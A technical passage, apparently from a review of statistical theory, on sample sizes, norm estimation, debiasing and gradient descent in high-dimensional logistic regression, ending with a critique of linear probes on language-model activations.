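- d/(Rε²) when R lies between 1 and 1/ε;
- d/ε when R is larger than 1/ε.

In the first regime the labels are nearly fair coin flips. Turning the teacher by a small angle θ changes its weighted sum on a typical input by about Rθ, which changes the label's probability by about Rθ/4. Each label therefore carries information of order R²θ² about the turn, so estimating the teacher's direction in d dimensions to within error ε takes on the order of d/(R²ε²) labels.

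In the second regime, most labels are almost certain and would stay the same if the teacher turned slightly. Only inputs within about 1/R of the hyperplane are informative, and they make up a fraction of order 1/R of the sample, so the information per example falls from R²θ² to Rθ².

When R exceeds 1/ε, the band of inputs with uncertain labels is narrower than the student's allowed error ε. The useful labels are then those on which the remaining plausible teachers disagree. These make up a fraction of order ε of all inputs, and noise hardly affects them. About d such labels are enough to shrink the error by a constant factor, and collecting them takes about d/ε examples.

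For a fixed teacher, the student passes through the last two regimes in reverse order as n grows. Its direction error falls like d/n until it reaches 1/R, at n of order Rd, and then falls like √(d/(nR)). The logistic fit also begins to exist at n of order Rd.

Take d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, an angle of 5.7 degrees. The theorem gives only orders of magnitude, but the Bayes-optimal equation and the formula for the averaging student supply the constants:

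| R | Order from the theorem | Examples needed, Bayes-optimal method | Examples needed, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400,000 | 1.7 million | 1.8 million |
| 2 | 50,000 | 165,000 | 270,000 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 55,000 | 176,000 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 19,000 | 157,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 14,000 | 156,000 |

Averaging stops improving as R grows, because random contributions from inputs far from the hyperplane keep disturbing its direction.

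The proof that no method can do better starts from the roughly (1/ε)^d directions that are far enough apart to matter. To tell them all apart, the sample must carry information of order d·ln(1/ε), and a local version of the argument removes the logarithm. For very large R, the proof uses Cover's count of labellings instead. Hyperplanes can label n points in at most about (en/d)^d ways, and this number must be at least the number of directions to distinguish. These bounds have the right order but very small constants. At R = 5 in the example, the proved minimum is 271 examples, fewer than the number of weights.

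To match the lower bounds, Hsu and Mazumdar used a different student in each regime. They used averaging for weak teachers, minimised the number of training errors for strong ones, and minimised the ReLU loss in between. The ReLU loss is zero on a correctly classified example and otherwise equals the absolute value of the student's weighted sum, b. The logistic loss is the ReLU loss plus ln(1 + e^(−|b|)). This second term ignores the label, and its average depends only on the student's norm. With unlimited data and a fixed student norm, the same direction therefore minimises both losses, and a student can learn it from the ReLU loss without knowing R.

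Their intermediate student has the practical drawback of requiring non-convex optimisation. The ReLU loss is convex, but its minimum over all weights is trivially at zero, so it has to be minimised over unit vectors. Matsumoto and Mazumdar (2025) found a fast way around this with an algorithm that repeatedly adds to the weights a multiple of the average of label times input over the misclassified examples, then rescales the weights to length one. It reaches the optimal order, up to logarithms, after about log₂ log₂(n/d) rounds, or three at α = 100. Hsu and Mazumdar also asked whether ordinary logistic regression achieves the optimal order.

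### When the logistic fit exists, and its excess loss

Chardon and colleagues answered yes for all n above the order at which the fit exists. For a logistic teacher with R at least e and any t ≥ 0, they proved that if n ≥ C₁R(d + t), then with probability at least 1 − e^(−t) the MLE exists and its test loss exceeds the teacher's by at most

C₂ (d + t)/n.

The constants do not depend on n, d or R. The bound has the same form as the textbook limit, in which the excess averages d/(2n). The norm R appears only in the condition on n. The theorem also gives a direction error of order √(d/(nR)), with no logarithmic factor.

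In the proof, the average loss near the teacher's weights has curvature of order 1/R perpendicular to the teacher and only 1/R³ along it. These curvatures stay within constant factors over an ellipsoid that extends a distance of order R along the teacher and of order 1 perpendicular to it. In units where the ellipsoid's radius is of order 1/√R, the random slope of the training loss at the teacher's weights shifts the minimum by about √(d/n). The condition n > C₁Rd makes this shift smaller than the radius, so the minimum lies inside the ellipsoid because the training loss is convex.

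R drops out of the excess loss because of the same curvatures. The squared sideways error is of order Rd/n, and the squared norm error is at most of order R³d/n. Multiplying each error by its curvature cancels the power of R and leaves d/n.

Earlier results had needed many more examples. Chinot, Lecué and Lerasle (2020) had covered a much wider class of inputs, and Ostrovskii and Bach (2021) had improved the dependence on R for Gaussian ones. Kuchelmeister and van de Geer then came within a logarithm of the right answer, for probit labels. At a fixed confidence level and up to constants, the bounds compare as follows:

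| Work | Examples required | Bound on excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chinot, Lecué and Lerasle | e^(cR) d | e^(cR) d/n |
| Ostrovskii and Bach | R⁸ d log⁴R | R³ d/n |
| Kuchelmeister and van de Geer | R d log n | (d log n)/n |
| Chardon and colleagues | R d | d/n |

At R = 10, the second condition asks for more than 10⁸ examples per dimension, whereas the exact threshold is 10.1.

Chardon and colleagues also bounded how fast the transition occurs. When n is well above order Rd, the probability that the fit fails to exist decays exponentially in n/R, and no faster. When n is well below order Rd, the probability that the fit exists is at most about e^(−√d). This second result applies when n ≤ Rd/200, and a sample with n ≤ d is separable anyway, so it adds something only for R above 200. The exact curve is still the better way to locate the transition.

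### Other inputs and wrong models

Some light-tailed inputs require far more examples than Gaussian inputs for the MLE to exist. Suppose every input coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the teacher puts all its weight on the first coordinate. Its weighted sum is then always R or −R, and each label contradicts the sum's sign with probability below e^(−R). If no label does, the teacher separates the sample and the MLE does not exist. Chardon and colleagues conclude that with n ≤ 0.1 e^R examples, the MLE exists with probability at most 0.1. At R = 10 and d = 20, 2,200 examples are usually too few, while Gaussian inputs would need about 200. The exponential factor in the bound of Chinot, Lecué and Lerasle is therefore unavoidable for inputs as general as theirs.

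The difference lies in the inputs near the teacher's hyperplane. Some Gaussian inputs always lie there, and they still vary in other directions. Chardon and colleagues turned both properties into conditions. The fraction of inputs within a distance s of the hyperplane must be at most proportional to s, down to s = 1/R. A fraction of order 1/R must lie within about 1/R of the hyperplane, and these inputs must vary in every other direction about as much as Gaussian inputs would. If the inputs also have light tails, the Gaussian results hold up to a factor of log⁴R. Log-concave distributions satisfy the conditions at every R.

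Inputs of ±1 can satisfy them too, if the teacher spreads its weight evenly over all coordinates. The proof randomly shuffles the coordinates of an input, which leaves the teacher's weighted sum unchanged but changes the sums for other weight vectors, giving the required variation. This works for R up to order √d. Beyond that, the teacher's sum can no longer come close enough to zero when d is odd, and the required number of examples again grows exponentially, now in R/√d.

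If the labels do not follow a logistic model, R is the norm of the weights with the lowest average logistic loss. The guarantee then holds for n of order R(d + Rt), with excess loss of order (d + Rt)/n, both up to log⁴R. Compared with the case where the logistic model is correct, only the confidence term t is larger, by a factor of R, and the dependence on d is the same. Chardon and colleagues showed that this extra factor is necessary by constructing a label distribution with Gaussian inputs.

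### Why the norm is hard to learn

These results also bound the norm error by a term of order √(R³d/n), which grows with R. In *Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE*, Chen and Mazumdar examined how much of this error any method could avoid.

The average gradient of the logistic loss depends on the teacher only through its direction and ν(R) = E[yu], the quantity that sets the averaging student's overlap. A student can infer R from ν, but ν barely changes once R is large:

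| R | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ν(R) | 0.413 | 0.606 | 0.751 | 0.785 | 0.798 |

Doubling the teacher's norm R from 5 to 10 raises ν by only 0.034. The slope of ν is 2E[u²σ′(Ru)], which falls like 2.6/R³. One factor of 1/R comes from the shrinking share of inputs with uncertain labels. The other two come from u², because these inputs have coordinates u of order 1/R along the teacher. Lengthening the teacher therefore hardly changes their weighted sums, while turning it changes them much more because the inputs' other coordinates are of order 1.

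A label's information about R is therefore of order R^(−3), and even a student given the exact direction has a norm error of at least order √(R³/n). Chen and Mazumdar proved this by comparing teachers of norms R and R + h. No test can reliably distinguish their samples unless h exceeds a constant multiple of √(R³/n). Classical theory gives the constant through the standard error 1/√(n E[u²σ′(Ru)]), which is 0.035 for R = 5 and n = 100,000.

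The dimension does not appear in this limit. It does appear in Chen and Mazumdar's improved bound for the MLE's norm, which is of order

√(R³/n) + R²d/n,

up to logarithms, when n is at least of order Rd.

### The extra term in the MLE's norm

The second term has the same size as the first correction to the student norm in the exact theory, d/(2nR E[u²σ′(Ru)]), which approaches 0.38 R²d/n as R grows. The exact theory gives this correction for fixed R, when n and d grow in proportion and d/n is small. Chen and Mazumdar conjecture that the term R²d/n is intrinsic to the MLE, but nobody has proved a matching lower bound for finite samples, where R may grow with n.

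Their simulations support the conjecture. With R = 5, d = 0.5 n^0.7 and n from 4,000 to 64,000, the average excess norm stayed close to the prediction. It was also close when R grew as n^0.15. For d = 1,000 and n = 100,000 at R = 5, the formula gives an excess of 0.12, more than three times the unavoidable random error of 0.035.

Learning the direction on one part of the data and refitting only the norm on another makes the norm too small instead of too large. If the learned direction has overlap r with the teacher's, the refit converges to a norm whose ν equals r·ν(R), which is below the teacher's. Since 1 − r is about d/(2nR²E[σ′(Ru)]), where n counts the examples used for the direction, and ν(R) equals 2R E[σ′(Ru)], the shortfall equals the MLE's excess to leading order, with the opposite sign. Refitting the norm on the same data as the direction would return the MLE. The sign differs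 because, in that case, the training examples have already pulled the student's weighted sums towards their own labels, which makes those labels look more predictable than new ones would be.

### Removing the bias

Chen and Mazumdar's four-step debiased estimator measures the misalignment on a third part of the data and adds back what the refit loses.

1. **Direction.** Fit the MLE to the first part of the sample and keep only its direction.

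2. **Norm along that direction.** Fit a logistic regression with a single weight to the second part. The result, Q, satisfies ν(Q) ≈ r·ν(R).

3. **The missing part.** For each example in the third part, multiply twice the residual (the label, written as 0 or 1, minus the student's probability) by the component of the input perpendicular to the learned direction. The resulting vectors have a mean of length √(1 − r²)·ν(R), pointing towards the part of the teacher that the student missed. To estimate the squared length of this mean, average the inner products over all pairs of different examples.

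4. **Combine.** Add the squares. Since r² + (1 − r²) = 1, the sum of ν(Q)² and the estimate from step 3 approximates ν(R)². Take the square root and look up the norm that has this value of ν.

Step 3 uses inner products between pairs of different examples because their independent noise contributes zero on average. The squared length of the averaged vector would include the noise in all d − 1 perpendicular coordinates, which adds up to a positive amount.

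The resulting norm error is of order √(R³/n) whenever n is at least of order Rd, which matches the lower bound that holds for every method. In simulations with R = 1, n from 6,000 to 96,000 and d from about 300 to 2,900, the debiased norm was much more accurate than the MLE's, and its error fell faster as n grew. At R = 5, d = 1,000 and n = 100,000, splitting the sample roughly doubles the random error, to nearly 0.07, but this is still below the MLE's bias of 0.12.

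Combining this norm with the MLE's direction gives the best possible order for the whole weight vector,

√(Rd/n) + √(R³/n).

The first term is the sideways error and the second is the norm error. The MLE itself reaches this order, up to logarithms, once n is at least of order Rd·min(d, R²). Below that, its norm bias can dominate, but removing the bias often helps only modestly. In the example above, the sideways error is about 0.37, so removing a norm error of 0.12 reduces the total error by about 5%. The correction matters most when the goal is to estimate the norm, or when R is large and n is not far above Rd.

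### Gradient descent

All these results describe the minimiser of the loss, and an algorithm still has to find it. Chen and Mazumdar (2026), in *Finite-Sample Performance of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression with Gaussian Design*, followed gradient descent from zero weights on the average logistic loss. For a step size η between 0.1 and 7.9, they proved that after t steps the distance from the teacher's weights is at most

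(1 − c/R³)ᵗ R + C √(R⁵d/n),

provided that n is at least of order R⁶d log n. The upper limit on η is close to 8, twice the inverse of the largest curvature, which is about 1/4 when n is much larger than d.

The factor 1 − c/R³ again comes from the flat loss along the teacher. Near the solution, a step multiplies the norm error by 1 − ηE[u²σ′(Ru)] and the sideways error by 1 − ηE[σ′(Ru)]. With η = 4, reducing the norm error tenfold takes about 70 steps at R = 5 and about 470 at R = 10. The same reduction in the sideways error takes only about 7 steps at R = 5 and 14 at R = 10. A student that stops early therefore has nearly the right direction but a weight vector that is too short.

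The statistical term √(R⁵d/n) is larger than the MLE's error, although gradient descent converges to the MLE whenever it exists. The gap comes from how the proof handles noise in the gradient. This noise is of order √(d/(nR)), and almost all of it is perpendicular to the teacher, where the curvature is of order 1/R. The proof treats all of it as if it pointed along the teacher, where the curvature is only of order 1/R³, and so multiplies it by R³. The theorem is informative about the speed of training, but the bounds for the MLE describe the final error better.

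Larger steps can speed up the slow direction. The greatest curvature around the teacher's weights is E[σ′(Ru)], which is about 0.4/R for large R and far below 1/4. So once the student is within a distance of order 1/R of the teacher, steps of order R are stable, and the rate improves to 1 − c/R². To first order, the step η = 1/E[σ′(Ru)] removes the error perpendicular to the teacher's weights in a single step. Chen and Mazumdar tested this step size at R = 8, d = 100 and n = 80,000, where η = 20.6. Training reached its final error within a few steps, much faster than with η = 4.

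Their starting point favoured this result because it was the teacher's weights plus a random vector of length one, which in 100 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the teacher's weights. At R = 8, the larger step removes about 4.8% of an error in the norm per step instead of 0.9%, which is still slow. Large steps are also risky away from the teacher. On samples that are not separable, gradient descent cannot settle at the minimum if the step is too large for the curvature there, and Chen and Mazumdar cite examples in which steps below that limit also lead to a repeating cycle.

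The June paper also contains a first attempt at learning the norm separately. It averages the label times the input's coordinate along a learned direction, then takes the norm whose ν equals that average. The norm error includes a term of order R³/√n, larger than the optimal √(R³/n), because every input adds noise to the average, even inputs far from the hyperplane, where labels are nearly certain. The one-weight logistic fit in the August method avoids this because it uses residuals, which are close to zero on such inputs. With the direction known, averaging has a standard error 3.6 times as large as the logistic fit's at R = 5, and almost 9 times as large at R = 10.

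## Beyond isotropic Gaussian inputs, and estimating the teacher's norm from data

The exact equations for the test error assume independent standard normal inputs and a known teacher norm R. Real inputs are usually correlated, many take only a few values, and users do not know R.

### Correlated Gaussian inputs

Mean-zero normal inputs with covariance matrix Σ can be written as x = Lz, where z has independent standard normal entries and LLᵀ = Σ. Then w·x = (Lᵀw)·z. The logistic loss depends on the weights only through these sums, so fitting w to the correlated inputs is equivalent to fitting Lᵀw to the independent ones. Zhao, Sur and Candès (2020), in *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models*, used this change of variables to extend the theory of the unpenalised fit to any covariance matrix of full rank.

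R becomes the length of Lᵀw∗, which is the standard deviation of the teacher's weighted sum w∗·x. Q is the standard deviation of the student's weighted sum, and r is the correlation between the two sums. With these definitions, the separability threshold, the three equations of Sur and Candès, and the test errors stay the same.

However, R now depends on how the teacher's weights line up with the correlations. Suppose that neighbouring inputs have correlation 0.5, that the correlation halves with each further step, and that the teacher's weight vector has length 3. If all the weights are equal, R is 3√3 ≈ 5.2. If they alternate in sign, neighbouring contributions partly cancel and R is √3 ≈ 1.7. The MLE needs about 5.6 examples per dimension in the first case and 2.7 in the second.

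Correlation also makes individual weights noisier. The noise on the weight of input j has standard deviation s/(√n cⱼ), where cⱼ is the standard deviation of that input given all the others. With a neighbour correlation of 0.5 the noise is 29% larger than for independent inputs, and with 0.8 it more than doubles. The user can estimate cⱼ by regressing input j on the others. Zhao and colleagues tested the formula with known parameters on 100,000 data sets with a neighbour correlation of 0.5, n = 4,000 and d = 800. Their 95% intervals contained the true weight 94.99% of the time.

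### Why a ridge penalty breaks the invariance

A ridge penalty depends on the length of w, and the change of variables does not preserve length. Let θ = Lᵀw, with L the symmetric square root of Σ and the axes along its eigenvectors. The penalty is then

½ λd Σₖ θₖ²/μₖ,

where μₖ is the variance of the inputs along direction k. Weights along low-variance directions cost more. The test error therefore depends on where the teacher's weights lie as well as on R, and the ridge equations for independent inputs no longer apply.

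The effect is easy to calculate for a very strong penalty, which turns the student into the averaging student. If all the teacher's weights lie along directions of variance μ, the overlap is

r = ν / √(ν² + M/(αμ²)),

where M is the mean of the squared variances over all directions. Suppose that half the directions have variance 1.8 and half have 0.2, so that M = 1.64. For R = √5 and α = 5, the classification errors are:

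| Inputs and teacher | No penalty | Very strong ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs of variance 1 | 26.5% | 27.5% |
| Teacher in the high-variance directions | 26.5% | 24.8% |
| Teacher in the low-variance directions | 26.5% | 44.5% |

More data does not always fix this. The average of label times input tends to a multiple of Σw∗, not of w∗. If the teacher has equal weights in all directions, the averaging student's overlap never rises above 0.96 in this example, even with unlimited data. Penalising wᵀΣw instead of |w|² restores the invariance but requires Σ, which can be estimated from unlabelled inputs.

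### Inputs that are not normal

Genetic data make a natural test, because each input counts the copies of a gene variant and is 0, 1 or 2. *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression* simulates 800 independent, standardised inputs of this kind, with n = 4,000 and R = √5. Plotted against the true weights, the fitted weights scattered around a line of slope 1.499, the same slope as for normal inputs. Zhao and colleagues then simulated variants correlated with their neighbours, as in real genomes, using 5,000 examples and 1,454 inputs. For an irrelevant input, the textbook p-values were small far too often, while the corrected ones were close to uniform.

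The theory carries over because the loss depends on the inputs only through sums of many independent terms, and such sums are nearly normal when no single term dominates. This argument fails in Chardon and colleagues' example of ±1 inputs, where one term dominates.

Spreading the weights evenly is not always enough, though. An elliptical input is a normal vector multiplied by a random factor ρ, which all its coordinates share. The coordinates can be uncorrelated, but every weighted sum contains ρ, so the sums are not normal if ρ varies.

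Multiplying an example by a positive number does not move it across a hyperplane, so once the labels are fixed, the factors ρ do not affect separability. Dividing them out leaves Gaussian inputs and a teacher whose norm, Rρ, varies between examples. Short inputs get noisier labels, which makes the sample harder to separate. For example, if ρ is 0.5 for half the inputs and 1.32 for the rest, which keeps the variance at 1, the band of uncertain labels is on average 1.38 times as wide, and for large R the threshold falls from 0.985 R to at most about 0.71 R.

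Tang and Ye give a threshold formula for elliptical inputs that leaves ρ inside V. This makes no difference when the lengths hardly vary, as with Gaussian inputs in high dimensions, but the formula is wrong when they vary a lot. Suppose half the inputs are so short that their labels are coin flips and the other half so long that their labels are clean. Dividing out the lengths gives a threshold teacher with a 25% flip rate and a threshold of α ≈ 2.25. With ρ left in V, the formula gives α = 4, which would be the threshold if only the coin-flip half constrained the hyperplane.

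### What universality proofs assume

In this field, universality means that the error depends on the inputs only through their means and covariances. Mallory, Huang and Austern (2025), in *Universality of High-Dimensional Logistic Regression and a Novel CGMT under Dependence*, proved it for logistic regression with a ridge penalty, showing that the training loss and test error converge to their values for Gaussian inputs with the same covariances. Earlier proofs required independent examples, but this one also allows dependence within blocks of fixed size, dependence within a fixed distance, and certain kinds of dependence that fade quickly. Examples that are dependent but uncorrelated give the same limiting errors as independent ones.

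The main assumptions are:

- The inputs have mean zero and light tails, and the labels come from a logistic teacher.
- No weight dominates. The largest weight of the teacher has to shrink as d grows, and so does the student's, which has to be checked case by case.
- Every weighted sum with such weights approaches a normal distribution. Elliptical inputs of varying length fail here.
- For the test error, the student norm in the matching Gaussian problem settles to a single value.

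Mallory and colleagues used the theorem to study data augmentation, which adds altered copies of each example to the training set. The copies of one example depend on each other, so a proof for independent examples does not cover them. One kind of augmentation shuffles input coordinates that affect the teacher's output in the same way, and another flips the signs of coordinates that do not affect it. They found that augmentation lowered the test error significantly when the user knew the full structure of the problem, but could have a negligible effect when the user knew only part of it.

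Flipping the signs of inputs the teacher ignores shows why. With many flipped copies, an ignored input appears equally often with either sign for the same label. Because the loss is convex, the best weight for that input is zero, so augmentation in effect deletes it. If the teacher ignores half the inputs and the user knows which, deleting them doubles α. For R = √5, going from α = 5 to 10 lowers the error from 26.5% to 23.6%. If the user can identify only a tenth of the ignored inputs, α rises to 5.26 and the error falls by roughly a third of a percentage point.

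### Estimating R

Chen and Mazumdar's estimators of R split the sample and assume isotropic inputs. Sur and Candès proposed a method that works for any covariance, based on an idea from Boaz Nadler and Rina Barber. Their ProbeFrontier method uses the separability threshold as a measuring device:

1. Draw random subsamples of decreasing size, with many subsamples at each size.
2. Check each one for separability with a linear program.
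3. Find the size at which half the subsamples are separable, divide it by d, and look up the norm that has this threshold.

With n = 4,000, d = 400 and R = √5, the crossing comes at about 1,230 examples. Across 6,000 simulated data sets, the estimate of R averaged 2.277 against a true value of 2.236, and the resulting m and s were within 1% of their true values. Zhao and colleagues used estimated parameters on correlated inputs, and their 95% intervals had 94.8% coverage. The method is computationally demanding, since a scan from the full sample down to the crossing requires solving over 11,000 linear programs in the settings that Sur and Candès used.

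*SLOE* (2021) introduced a faster method that needs only one fit. It estimates the student norm Q and then finds the R that gives this Q in the three equations. At α = 10, for instance, Q = 2.82 corresponds to R = 2.24. Q is the spread of the sums bᵢ that the student would give without example i, but training has already pulled these sums to vᵢ. Instead of refitting the model n times, SLOE reverses the pull with

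bᵢ ≈ vᵢ + τᵢ ℓ′(vᵢ), with τᵢ = xᵢᵀ Hᵢ⁻¹ xᵢ,

where Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss without example i. The variance of the bᵢ estimates Q², and it converges to the right value for a logistic teacher in the proportional limit. *An Adaptively Resized Parametric Bootstrap for Inference in High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2022) extends the formula to other output functions, without a proof of convergence.

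Both methods depend on the labels being logistic. A threshold teacher with 10% of its labels flipped has a separability threshold of 3.0, so ProbeFrontier would return R ≈ 2.1, the norm of a logistic teacher with the same threshold. The user would conclude that the lowest achievable error is 21%, when it is actually 10%.

### Doing without R

Bellec (2022), in *Observable Adjustments in Single-Index Models for Regularized M-Estimators with Bounded p/n*, estimates the overlap directly. The labels may depend on the teacher's weighted sum in any way, and the user need not know how. Without a penalty, the estimator simplifies to

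r² ≈ 1 − α τ² · mean(ℓ′(vᵢ)²) / mean(bᵢ²),

where τ is the common value that the τᵢ approach. By the first of Sur and Candès's equations, the quantity subtracted from 1 is the share of Q² that is perpendicular to the teacher. In the worked example at α = 5, this share is 0.29 and r is 0.845. The sign of r remains unknown.

Bellec's simulations confirmed the estimates when the label rule changed from linear to logistic, threshold or Poisson. The proofs require Gaussian inputs and a smooth convex loss. They also require either a strongly convex penalty, such as ridge, or both more examples than dimensions and finite fitted weights. With a penalty, the formula has extra terms that involve the input covariance.

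A user can compare losses and penalties by their estimated overlaps without setting data aside. The overlap alone does not determine the test error, but the user can estimate that error as the share of examples whose label contradicts the sign of the sum bᵢ.

### Probes on language-model activations

The linear probes of Gao and colleagues are a hard case because activations are correlated and not normal. Gao and colleagues took the last-token activations of each sentence at every layer and standardised each component. Of the 168 combinations of layer and data set they tested, 152 were linearly separable. On separable samples, ProbeFrontier can give only a lower bound on R, and SLOE cannot be used because it needs a finite fit. Gao and colleagues tuned λ on held-out examples, which requires no estimate of R.

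They also checked whether the theory describes real activations. For each of the 12 combinations of two models, three data sets and two layers, they varied n at fixed d by subsampling and compared the probe's held-out accuracy with a prediction. The rank correlation between the two had a median of 0.86 and a minimum of 0.60, and the linear correlation had a median of 0.90 and a minimum of 0.83.

This support is weaker than it may seem. Gao and colleagues trained an auxiliary classifier to stand in for the teacher, measured how closely the probe's weighted sums followed it at each n, and put the result into the accuracy formula, rather than solving the ridge equations. The comparison therefore tests the step from overlap to accuracy, but not the step from α, R and λ to overlap. They also reported each setting at the λ with the best rank correlation. Accuracy usually rises with n, so any prediction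 that rises with n would have a high rank correlation. A stricter test would estimate R at one sample size and use it to predict the accuracy at the others.

The isotropic picture fails for one of their baselines, which uses the difference between the mean activations of the two classes as its direction and is essentially the averaging student. For independent inputs, students that agree more with each other across samples are also closer to the teacher. Here, directions refitted after dropping a fifth of the data had a median cosine similarity of 0.99 for the averaging baseline and 0.90 for the tuned probe, yet the baseline's accuracy was 7 points lower on average. Correlated inputs can produce this pattern because averaging converges reliably to the direction of Σw∗, which may point well away from w∗.
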